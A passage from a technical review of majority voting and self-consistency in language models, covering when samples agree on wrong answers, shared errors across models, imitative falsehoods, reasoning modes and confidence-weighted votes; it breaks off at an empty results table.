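Because the rule averaged entropy over all tokens, it in effect measured how predictable the prose was rather than the answer. Qwen's solutions were about 600 tokens long, and only one of those tokens was the answer. In a subset of solutions, the mean entropy was 0.2232 over all tokens, 0.2237 without the answer token, and 0.0536 at the answer token.

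Bahuguna drew 12,672 new samples from Qwen and measured the gap in log-probability between the option letter it wrote and the next most likely letter. In most of the samples that disagreed with the majority, the gap gave no indication that Qwen was uncertain. Their median gap was at least 20.4, which corresponds to odds of hundreds of millions to one. Bahuguna had preregistered thresholds for this result and tested them once, on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used.

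When samples from all questions are pooled, the gap is a little informative, exceeding 10 in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of wrong ones. But this mainly helps to distinguish questions that Qwen tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong. When Bahuguna compared correct and wrong samples on the same question, the difference was −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −5.0 to +2.1), so the gap does not detectably help to identify which of two disagreeing samples is right.

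A likely reason is that the written reasoning has already settled the answer by the time the model reaches the letter. If a chain of reasoning concludes "so the product is B", the next letter will be B whether or not the chemistry was sound. The measurements fit this account but do not show where in the text the decision was made. Bahuguna also never built a voting rule from the gap, and an attempt to repeat the test on a second model failed because a token limit cut off 29% of its solutions. (Some methods weight each vote by the model's confidence, which a later section covers.)

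Chen and colleagues showed GPT-4 each question with the vote's answer and asked it to predict whether the question was hard for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was right 65.7% of the time on college mathematics, 67.6% on business ethics and 71.7% on college chemistry, compared with 57.6%, 64.6% and 60.6% for always guessing the more common class. When GPT-3.5 made the same predictions, it did no better overall than always guessing the more common class.

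Their formula for the best number of votes needs estimates of question difficulty. In simulations built to follow the two-answer model, estimates from 100 questions were enough to find the best number exactly. The evidence from a real exam, GPQA Diamond, is weaker. Bahuguna rebuilt an estimator of this kind for it and at first reported that the estimator beat a simple baseline with 4 or 8 samples per question. Bahuguna then repeated the analysis with 20 different random draws, found that the advantage depended on the draw, and withdrew the conclusion.

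The size of the winning answer's lead helps show where more votes could change the result, but it reveals little about whether the change would be correct. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) took 16 samples on each of 1,000 questions, then drew 16 more for 201 of them. The most common answer changed on 33. Questions with a narrow lead accounted for most of the corrections, but they also carried the greatest risk of replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

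### Agreement on wrong answers

Many systems treat agreement among samples as a measure of confidence. The practice has some support on easier tasks. In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (2024), a study of training a model on its own votes, the share of samples that gave an answer tracked that answer's accuracy closely on grade-school mathematics and logic puzzles, and somewhat less closely on competition mathematics.

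*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on harder questions, using 265,000 samples. These are also assistant models, not pure imitators. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course each wrote their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond and AIME.

Agreement and correctness were positively related in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark. The rank correlation was weak to moderate, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59, where 1 would mean that more agreement always went with more correct votes. It was lowest for the largest model on GPQA. The table compares that model with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini on the same questions.

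| | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement | 82% | 89% |
| Votes that were correct | 52% | 48% |
| Votes with at least 80% agreement | 62% | 77% |
| Share of those votes that were wrong | 36% | 48% |

GPT-4.1's answers to the same question matched more often than the smaller model's, but they were no more accurate. Ding suggests that training on human preferences may concentrate probability on one answer without making it more likely to be right, but did not test this. The participants had not recorded which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with known versions on 48 questions. In that comparison, 48% of each model's votes were correct, and GPT-4.1's answers again matched more often.

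Using agreement to choose between models lowered accuracy in Ding's simulation, which passed a question to a larger model whenever a smaller one's samples disagreed. The system's best accuracy on GPQA was 36%, compared with 40% for using GPT-4.1 mini on every question, because the difficult questions went to a model that was more consistent but no better. Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. Stopping once the samples reached a consensus cut their average number from 50 to about 20 with no increase in wrong votes. Bahuguna's agreement rule similarly saved samples without improving accuracy.

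Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to ask why wrong samples agree so much. For each question, they estimated how often the model picked each wrong option in other participants' runs, and simulated independent votes with those probabilities. On GPQA, the simulation reproduced 81–93% of the agreement in runs where the vote was wrong. For five open-weight models that the researchers sampled themselves, it reproduced essentially all of the agreement. A stable preference for one wrong option can therefore explain most of the agreement.

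On AIME, which is not multiple-choice, the same simulation explained only 59–78% of GPT-4.1's agreement. Differences between runs could account for the rest, since each participant used a different prompt and the prompt can change which wrong answer the model is most likely to give.

### Shuffling the options

Language models can favour or avoid an option because of its position in the list, so a stable preference for a wrong option may not reflect a belief about science. To check for this, Ding took 48 GPQA questions, 12 for each correct letter, and drew 50 samples from both models with the options in their original order and in two random orders.

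GPT-4.1 mini's majority vote was right on 50% of the questions with the answer options in their original order and 29% after shuffling. The figures for GPT-4.1 were 46% and 39%. There were few questions, and the 95% intervals for mini (35–65% and 19–41%) overlap, so the fall in accuracy is only suggestive. The answers were more clearly unstable, since the vote picked the same content in every order on only 35% of the questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Both models also chose option D too rarely, about 15–16% of the time instead of 25%, whatever it contained.

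If a model tends to favor options in a certain position, a vote can pick a wrong answer by a wide margin for reasons unrelated to the question. Bahuguna kept the options in the same order for all 64 samples of a question, so this tendency may explain some of the wrong modal answers in that experiment. Changing the order between samples should spread such errors over several options and make them easier to outvote, but neither Bahuguna nor Ding tested this.

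Position cannot fully explain which wrong options models choose, because models from different companies often choose the same one. Ding gave the GPQA questions to three of Anthropic's Claude models, with only ten samples per question. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they picked the same option on 10 of 15 questions, while their general preferences for certain letters would predict about five. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched GPT-4.1 on 10 of 14, again about twice the expected number. Claude Opus 4.7 matched it on 6 of 12, which could be chance.

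Bahuguna cites a similar finding for stronger models from Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly, but they repeated 60% of their errors on at least 80% of a question's rewordings. The two models shared such errors 3.5 times as often as they would have if their mistakes were unrelated.

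Models make some of the same errors on GPQA, so adding votes from another model gives less protection than it would if the models erred independently. Some of these shared errors may be faults in the benchmark. All four models that Ding compared rejected the official answer on six of 46 questions, and on one of these they all chose the same alternative. Other shared errors may come from training data that the models have in common, including mistakes that many people make.

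## Questions that many people get wrong in the same way

Models from different companies sometimes choose the same wrong answer, and one possible reason is that they learned it from the same people. The effect on a vote depends on how many shared mistakes models pick up and how often such a mistake becomes the most common answer.

### False answers learned from human text

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes falsehoods that a model learns by imitation from those it produces because it has learned too little. Asked to multiply 1241 by 123, GPT-3 answered 14812, about a tenth of the correct value. Few people would write that number, and a better imitator would avoid it. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. This is an imitative falsehood, a false answer that is highly probable given the text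 the model learned from, so better imitation should make such answers more common.

To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested one batch on the largest GPT-3, dropped the questions it consistently got right, and kept 437. They wrote the other 380 without testing them. Most of the models in the study were purely imitation models. The researchers graded each model's greedy answers by hand.

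| | True answers | True and informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 37.0% | 14.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 20.4% | 18.2% |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 43.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.8% | 18.2% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion, told to avoid myths | 58.1% | 21.4% |
| One person with internet access | 94% | 87% |

The larger models gave fewer true answers, but "I have no comment" and irrelevant remarks count as true. The smaller models' answers were often true only because they were vague. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose slightly with model size, so the larger models were mostly replacing vague answers with specific false ones.

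Dropping the questions that GPT-3 got right lowered its score, but this doesn't fully explain why larger models scored worse. On the 380 questions that weren't tested this way, the average truth score still fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.284 for the largest. Awkward wording doesn't explain the decline either, because larger models did better when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia. In one such pair, GPT-3 said that broomsticks can be used for flying, but that mops can be used to clean floors.

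The gap between the human participant and GPT-3 is surprising for a model that imitates people. However, one person with a web browser doesn't represent people in general, and the text people write doesn't reliably show what they believe. For example, people often write about the bad luck that follows a broken mirror and seldom write that nothing happens. A falsehood can therefore be the most common answer in text even if most people know better.

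Selecting by the model's own probabilities didn't help. Lin and colleagues also drew 20 answers at temperature 1 and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones.

Lin and colleagues later added results that reversed the decline with size. In three newer model families, larger versions were more truthful on a multiple-choice form of the test. One of them, Gopher, was a pretrained model whose makers had filtered its training text more heavily for quality, so imitating better text may have been enough to reverse the decline. InstructGPT was trained on human preferences. Anthropic's model was trained to behave as if a prompt for honesty were always present, and without that training it still became less truthful with size. The best of the newer systems, WebGPT, could search the web but still scored well below humans. All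 these models date from 2021 and 2022. Chen, Davis and colleagues later found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on TruthfulQA changed direction as they added votes, which suggests that its most common answer was right on some questions and wrong on others.

### The wrong options that students choose

TruthfulQA does not record how many people believe each falsehood. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) uses data on how many students chose each wrong answer to 3,202 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, biology, physics and other subjects. At least 50 students answered each four-option question, and they were right 60.5% of the time on average.

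Researchers tested Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, taking the option letter with the highest probability as each model's answer. A majority vote over a very large number of sampled one-letter answers would choose the same letter, so voting would not correct any of the errors they counted.

When a model was wrong, it chose the students' most common wrong option 49% to 59% of the time. A random choice among the three wrong options would do so 33% of the time. The fourth column below is the product of the second and third.

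| Model | Wrong answers | Share on the students' top wrong option | Number of such errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 1,781 | 51.6% | about 919 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 794 | 56.5% | about 449 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 435 | 59.3% | about 258 |

The biggest model made far fewer errors than the smaller ones, but a larger share of its errors matched the students'. Its remaining errors were presumably on harder questions, where students may also tend to choose the same wrong option, so the larger share doesn't necessarily mean that larger models reason more like students.

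When the model was given only the question and Liu and colleagues scored the text of each option separately, the match was weaker and the share fell to between 39% and 44%. They suggest that seeing the options side by side is closer to how students work. Separate scoring also favors naturally phrased options, and phrasing has little to do with what students believe.

The overlap is good evidence that models and students tend to choose the same wrong options, but weaker evidence that models learned this from people. Test writers design wrong options to be tempting, and an option that closely resembles the right answer could mislead students and models for separate reasons. Given the students' average score, they also probably chose the right answer more often than any single wrong option on most questions.

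### Intuitive errors that appeared and then went away

Psychologists use the cognitive reflection test to see whether people check an answer that comes to mind easily. In one version, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave after 60 days, and the question is when the cave was half full. The right answer is 59 days, but many people say 30.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski gave 150 new variants of such problems to a series of OpenAI models, and a random selection of them to each of 500 people. They excluded 45 of the people, who admitted using a language model or other help. Because the variants were new, the models were unlikely to have memorised the answers.

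| | Correct | Intuitive but wrong | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% | 43% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% |

The smallest models rarely gave the intuitive answer because they rarely understood the question. Only the largest GPT-3 models gave it often, and they did so more often than people. One likely reason is that the experiment ran at temperature 0, which, like a large vote, can make a mistake nearly certain if most samples would contain it. Hagendorff and colleagues did not draw repeated samples to check this explanation.

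The companion study *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023) included two pretrained models, BLOOM and LLaMA. BLOOM gave intuitive wrong answers to 56% of the tasks and LLaMA to 63%. The tasks included 50 trick questions, such as where whales have their gills. GPT-3 accepted the false premise in 72% of the trick questions, although it correctly stated the facts needed to spot each one when the researchers asked about them directly. Its most common answer was therefore often wrong for reasons other than lack of knowledge.

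Asking GPT-3 to use algebra cut its intuitive wrong answers from 80% to 29%, but raised its other wrong answers from 15% to 43%. This could still improve a majority vote a lot, because mistakes in algebra tend to lead to different wrong answers. The experiment used only one answer per problem, so it can't show how many votes would have changed.

ChatGPT-4 almost never made the intuitive error on these problems. Written reasoning explains only part of the improvement, since the model still solved 88% of the problems when Hagendorff and colleagues told it to give the shortest possible answer. Instruction tuning alone can't explain it either, because GPT-3-davinci-003 had already received it. OpenAI did not publish enough about the later models to determine which change was responsible.

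Even GPT-3 could avoid some of these errors without new training. On the doubling problems, its accuracy rose from 12% to 92% with seven solved examples in the prompt. On the bat-and-ball type, where people subtract two prices instead of solving an equation, 30 examples raised it from 0% to about 78%. A mistake can therefore be the most common answer under one prompt and rare under another.

### Voting where nothing can check the answer

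*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voting makes models more truthful when no checker is available. The study used five instruction-tuned models with 4 to 235 billion parameters and drew 25 samples per question at each of the temperatures 0.7 and 1.0. Every question had two possible answers. The study took 100 questions each from BoolQ (facts), Com2Sense (common sense) and a new set about events after the models' training data ended, plus 35 from Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level problems).

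They compared five ways of combining the samples: a plain vote, the single most confident answer, a vote weighted by stated confidence, a vote weighted by each answer's predicted popularity, and the "surprisingly popular" rule. None consistently improved accuracy. Each cell below gives the average accuracy in percent at temperature 1.0, first for one sample and then for the plain vote.

| Model | BoolQ | Exam | Future events | Com2Sense |
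|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 61.1 → 61.0 | 27.3 → 28.7 | 52.6 → 53.8 | – |
| GPT-oss-20B | 74.0 → 79.9 | 10.1 → 11.7 | 50.1 → 49.3 | 62.5 → 38.9 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 80.1 → 80.0 | 11.7 → 8.7 | 49.3 → 45.4 | 65.0 → 41.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8 → 77.0 | 28.2 → 25.1 | 49.8 → 50.0 | 51.7 → 28.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.9 → 69.9 | 21.4 → 20.2 | 51.8 → 52.1 | 75.6 → 77.1 |

With 100 questions, the 95% interval on a vote's accuracy extends eight to ten points either way, so gains of a few points could easily go unnoticed. The results for future events show only that a vote can't recover information the samples lack, since single answers were no better than a coin flip.

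The large losses on Com2Sense look like a scoring problem. If voting lowered GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from 62.5% to 38.9%, its samples would have to be right almost 40% of the time, on average, on the questions where the vote was wrong. With margins that narrow, the winner should often change from one set of 25 samples to another. But it changed between the two temperatures in only 1.5% of cases on this benchmark.

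The exam results are weak evidence about ordinary questions because the exam's makers selected questions that leading models had failed. When there are only two answers, a model that fails a question usually gives the wrong answer more often than the right one, so this selection removed most of the questions on which a vote would have succeeded. The five models in this study were not used for the selection but still scored low, so they must share many of the errors of the models that were.

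Two-answer questions are close to the least favourable case for a plurality vote, because wrong samples cannot split among several answers, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call them the most favourable case for this kind of polling. Their prompts also asked for just one word, whereas the gains that Wang and colleagues reported in 2022, including those on yes-or-no questions, came from sampling chains of written reasoning.

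### The surprisingly popular rule

A vote fails when only a minority knows the truth. The surprisingly popular rule tries to find that minority by asking everyone for their answer and for the share of people they expect to give each answer. It then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 80% of people say yes and expect 95% to agree with them. The other 20% know the answer is no, and also know that this is a common mistake, so they predict 80% for yes. The average prediction for yes is

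0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.92

Only 80% actually say yes, which is less than predicted. "No" gets 20% when people expected 8%, so the rule correctly picks it.

This works because the people who know the answer also know that others will get it wrong. Repeated samples from one model may not include such a group. In this experiment, one prompt asked for the answer and a separate prompt asked what percentage of language models would say yes, so no prediction came from a sample that already contained an answer.

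The rule can also rarely overturn the majority answer when a model gives the same answer nearly every time. If all 25 samples are "yes", the observed share is 100%, so the rule picks "yes" whenever the predicted share is lower. On BoolQ, the rule's accuracy was within about two points of the plain vote's for every model.

On the exam questions, doing the opposite of what the rule recommended was right 80% of the time. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues conclude that the signal can point away from the truth. But on questions selected because models get them wrong, reversing almost any method looks good. Reversing GPT-oss-120B's plain vote would have scored about 91%. (An appendix to the paper says instead that the rule brought large gains on the exam, which contradicts both the main text and the results for individual models.)

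### Do the gains in mathematics need a checker?

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that combining samples works in mathematics because a checker can filter out wrong answers. That is true of best-of-N with a proof checker or a test suite, but majority voting picks the most common answer without a checker. When Wang and colleagues used voting on grade-school math problems, they needed the answer key only to score the result.

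The paper's own data fit a simpler explanation, which is that voting works on its test problems because the most common answer is usually right. In 200 samples on each of 128 competition problems from MATH, the most common answer was wrong on only 3.9% to 25.8% of the problems, depending on the model. On the problems where it was wrong, the leading wrong answer made up 65% to 87% of all wrong samples, but some concentration is expected because only problems where a wrong answer won the vote are counted.

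Voting has also helped outside mathematics. Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, extended voting to answers that can't be counted by having a language model read all the samples and select the one most consistent with the rest. They report improvements on open-ended question answering and on summaries of long texts. In mathematics the method matched an ordinary vote. The gains on open-ended questions may not come from agreement alone, because the model reading the samples might also be judging their quality.

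The claim in *Consensus is Not Verification* is defensible only in a narrower form than its title suggests. Agreement among samples can't be used to detect that a model's most common answer is false, but majority voting can still improve the average score on questions where that answer is usually true.

### Errors that every sample repeats

Errors are hardest for a majority vote to correct when the samples never disagree. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all mean the same thing. They counted such errors in nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, using trivia and science questions.

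As the models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Voting therefore has fewer errors to correct in a larger model, and a greater share of that model's errors are ones that voting cannot correct.

The counts don't show whether larger models keep the same mistakes. Larger models' samples may be more alike, so some old errors may disappear while others that used to vary between samples become consistent.

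Measures of disagreement between samples can't detect these errors. One such measure, semantic entropy, groups samples by meaning and calculates how widely they spread over the groups. Tan and colleagues tested how well it separates right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when the model kept giving the same wrong answer.

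Most of these errors don't seem to be popular misconceptions. Llama3.1-70B made the same error just as consistently on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. If both models had learned these errors from widely repeated human mistakes, they would probably share more of them, although Llama may avoid some because it is five times larger. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, suggesting misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

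### Errors that different models share

Other studies find much more overlap, particularly on multiple-choice questions, where there are few wrong answers to choose from. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Questions that only one or two models missed may push this figure up.

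Majority voting helps when the best model is not known in advance. They conclude that it does not help, because a vote among the 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model 90.5%. But the average model scored only about 75%, and the vote beat 11 of the 15, so taking the vote would gain about nine or ten points, on average, over choosing a model at random. Someone who already knows which model is best should use that model instead.

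Models can agree because of shared habits unrelated to human beliefs, as well as shared knowledge. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed models 10,000 strings of 32 random characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models agreed more than chance would predict, with a correlation of up to 0.35. The measure accounts for each model's overall tendency to choose certain answers, so the models must have been reacting to something in the strings, perhaps the letters they contained. The experiment doesn't show how much these habits matter when a question has content.

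*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) measured the gain from voting across models from different companies. Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each answered every problem once. Averaged over five benchmarks, errors correlated at 0.68 between samples from the same model and at 0.47 between models from different families.

In one test, Qwen3-235B produced 12 candidate answers per problem. A plain vote over them scored 36.7% on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and choosing the candidate with the most support from the panel scored 56.7%. On the graduate science questions of GPQA, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 35.9%, which could be chance. Stronger panel members might explain part of the AIME 2024 gain, so Liu also compared mixed panels with repeated samples at equal average accuracy. Mixing models still added 12 to 17 points on AIME 2024, but the change was between −1 and 4 points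 on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

A vote across models cannot pick the right answer when they all give the same wrong one. This happened on 3.0% of GPQA questions, 4.0% of olympiad mathematics problems and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options. A shared preference among the models or errors in the answer key seem more likely to explain the MMLU-Pro figure than the multiple-choice format, which Liu says forces wrong answers to coincide. MMLU-Pro's ten options leave more room to disagree than GPQA's four, yet the models agreed on a wrong answer more often.

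Liu read all six of the GPQA questions on which the panel was unanimously wrong. Two were grading mistakes, where the agreed answer was right but in a different format. On a third, all four models gave an enthalpy of 1900 kJ per mole, while the key gave the same quantity per gram. The other three involved an assumption about how to count a particle's revolutions in an accelerator, a standard association between an absorption line and hydrogen gas, and missing details of a molecule's three-dimensional structure. Where the models really were wrong together, they had mostly applied a textbook habit where it didn't fit, and none of the six cases resembles a superstition or a popular myth. Strict grading probably affected more questions than these six, since the panel's vote scored only 36.9% on GPQA, below the 48% that Ding found for the older GPT-4.1.

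## Models trained to reason step by step

The strongest models of 2026 write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They learned to do this first by imitating human text in pretraining and then through reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reinforcement learning teaches the company's reasoning models to think at length before replying, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Rewarding correct answers makes a model more likely to give them, even when few people would have.

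The model's most common answer is therefore no longer simply the one people give most often. On the puzzle about bats filling a cave, for example, training that rewards the right answer, 59 days, can make it more common than the popular wrong answer, 30. But this reinforcement learning needs questions with answers someone can grade, and a popular mistake may survive on questions unlike those.

### The same weights with reasoning on and off

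Comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones are hard to interpret because the models usually also differ in size, data and training. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, a family of open models in which a flag in the prompt template turns a long chain of reasoning on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes on 1,171 questions from five benchmarks, drawing eight samples per question at temperature 0.6.

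Qwen3 is still not an imitation model with reasoning turned off, since it has had the same later training. It also still wrote about 1,400 tokens per question on average, against 6,300 with reasoning on, so it evidently showed some working. The experiment therefore measures the effect of long reasoning on a trained model's answers, but doesn't isolate the effect of the training itself.

Althoubi's main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong samples drawn at random from the same question give the same answer. If a question has n wrong samples, and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

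C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), with the sum over the different wrong answers.

Suppose two of eight samples are right and the other six give 12, 12, 12, 12, 15 and 20. The index is (4 × 3) / (6 × 5) = 0.4, and the vote returns 12. If the six wrong answers had all been different from each other, the index would have been 0 and the right answer would have won with two votes.

The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. Each figure below is an average over the questions with at least two wrong samples. (AMC is an American school competition, easier than AIME.)

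| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

If the flag made no difference, all ten comparisons would show a rise about one time in a thousand. The evidence is weaker than that, because the comparisons come from only two models answering the same questions, and four of the ten differences could individually be chance.

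A more serious worry is that the two modes fail on different questions. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model made at least two errors on 117 questions with reasoning off but only 25 with it on, and those 25 are presumably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions where both modes made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough questions left, by a median of 0.124, compared with 0.133 before.

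Althoubi also counts distinct answers, which fell from 522 to 339 for the smaller model on MATH-500 when reasoning was turned on. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the count includes correct answers and the model made far fewer errors with reasoning on, about 170 in 4,000 samples against about 620 with it off. With fewer errors, there were fewer chances for distinct wrong answers.

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the options are the same in both modes, and the index still rose. Althoubi argues that a preference for certain answer positions can't explain this, because the weights and the questions are also the same. The argument holds only if the preference is equally strong with and without long reasoning, which the experiment did not check.

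The pattern extends beyond Qwen3, at least in mathematics. Althoubi predicted in advance that reasoning models would score above 0.45 on MATH-500 and other models below it. All eight models tested scored as predicted, including two Olmo-3 reasoning models and two Gemma-3 models without reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, the two groups' scores overlapped.

### What a higher collision index means for a vote

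The index can rise even when no wrong answer has become more common. For example, a model with reasoning off might answer a question correctly in 30% of samples, make one particular mistake in 20%, and make ten other mistakes in 5% each. With reasoning on, the correct answer might rise to 70% and the ten other mistakes fall to 1% each, while the most common mistake stays at 20%. The index would rise from 0.13 to 0.46, even though the correct answer's lead over the most common mistake would grow from 10 to 50 percentage points.

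Reasoning could produce this rise by correcting idiosyncratic errors but not systematic ones, or by leading the model to make its most common mistake more often. The index doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the higher accuracy suggests that the first accounts for a good part of the change.

Reasoning also left far fewer questions on which a vote could fail. Althoubi counted the questions on which at most three of the eight samples were right. Reasoning cut their average share across the ten comparisons from 36.9% to 13.6%. The share fell most in competition mathematics (from 80% to 17% on AIME for the smaller model) and least on GPQA Diamond (from 47% to 34%).

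These two changes have opposite effects on the benefit of voting. When only a minority of samples are right, the vote can still succeed if the wrong answers differ from one another, but reasoning makes this less common. Among questions with one to three correct samples, the 8-billion-parameter model's vote was right 6.7% of the time with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. For the larger model, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. There were few such questions, and Althoubi treats the difference as only suggestive. But reasoning also moves many questions out of this group and into the one where the vote is nearly always right.

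The table shows the net result on MATH-500. Its last column gives the gain from voting as a share of the single-sample error rate.

| Model and mode | Tokens per sample | One sample | Vote over eight | Gain (points) | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, off | 1,200 | 84.4% | 89.4% | 5.0 | 32% |
| 8B, on | 5,251 | 94.8% | 96.4% | 1.6 | 31% |
| 32B, off | 878 | 85.4% | 89.8% | 4.4 | 30% |
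| 32B, on | 4,376 | 95.8% | 97.0% | 1.2 | 29% |

Voting removed about the same share of errors with and without reasoning. Averaged over all eight models on this benchmark, it removed 25.0% of the errors of reasoning models and 24.9% of the others'. The raw gain was about three times as large without reasoning, but a model that starts at 94.8% can gain at most 5.2 points. An earlier version of Althoubi's paper reported the threefold difference as a finding, and the current version withdraws it.

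The near-perfect balance is probably a coincidence of this benchmark. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16.3% of the reasoning models' errors and 9.1% of the other models' errors. For these models, there is little sign that more concentrated errors make voting less worthwhile overall.

In the same table, one sample with reasoning on was more accurate than a vote over eight samples with reasoning off, and it used fewer tokens. The smaller model used about 5,300 tokens instead of 9,600, and the larger used about 4,400 instead of 7,000.

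### Weighting votes by confidence

A plain vote counts every sample equally. If a model's confidence in a sample says something about whether it is right, giving confident samples more weight ought to help. Althoubi tested this with six kinds of signal:

- the probability of the answer's tokens
- the model's uncertainty over those tokens
- the length of the output
- the number of hedging words such as "maybe"
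- agreement with the other samples
- a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity

A seventh method combined all six. With eight models and five benchmarks, that made 280 tests against the plain vote.

None of the 280 showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would be expected to produce up to 14.

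Weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. If the plain vote was right in all the others, the net gain in accuracy from weighting is about 0.2 percentage points. The two rarely differed partly because a minority needs much larger weights to win. To overturn a vote of five to three, the three samples must carry on average more than 1.67 times the weight of the five, and most of these votes were more lopsided than that.

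Some signals looked strong before anyone used them in a vote. On MATH-500, output length separated right samples from wrong ones with scores of 0.84 to 0.93 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), with shorter outputs more often right. This is probably because hard questions take longer to answer. Length would then mostly separate easy questions from hard ones, which is of little use in a vote on any one question. Bahuguna's confidence signal on GPQA Diamond had the same weakness. Hedging words were a proxy for length. For the smaller Qwen3 model with reasoning on, their score fell from 0.81 to 0.47 once Althoubi controlled for length.

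In the combined method for the 8-billion-parameter model, the answer's probability had a positive coefficient with reasoning off and a negative one with it on. Althoubi takes this to mean that higher confidence in the final answer predicts an error when the model reasons. But a coefficient in a combined fit describes what a signal adds once the other five are known, so it doesn't establish that higher confidence alone predicts an error. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the coefficient was negative in both modes.

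This is good evidence that simple weights do little to improve a vote over eight samples. Weights could help more in larger votes. Althoubi also did not test methods that discard the least confident samples before counting.

### Overriding the vote

A system can take the vote and then look for a reason to overrule it, instead of adjusting the weights. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested this on 150 questions from five recent mathematics competitions, using three open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. Each vote was over 16 samples.

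The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one of the 16 samples was right in 87.7%, so a perfect way of choosing among the samples would have added 9.3 points. When the vote was wrong, the samples included a correct answer only 43% of the time (95% interval 32–56%). No method that only chooses among the samples could have corrected the other 57% of wrong votes.

Any further improvement has to come from new attempts. Ma and Zhang compared three kinds: eight more solutions from the same model, eight programs written by the same model and then run, and eight solutions from a different model, the helper. A new answer replaced the one chosen by the vote only if at least k of the eight new attempts agreed on it.

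They call a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression. With R rescues and D regressions in N cases, accuracy changes by (R − D)/N. Swapping one wrong answer for another doesn't affect accuracy. The table gives the average change in percentage points.

| Source of the new answer | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
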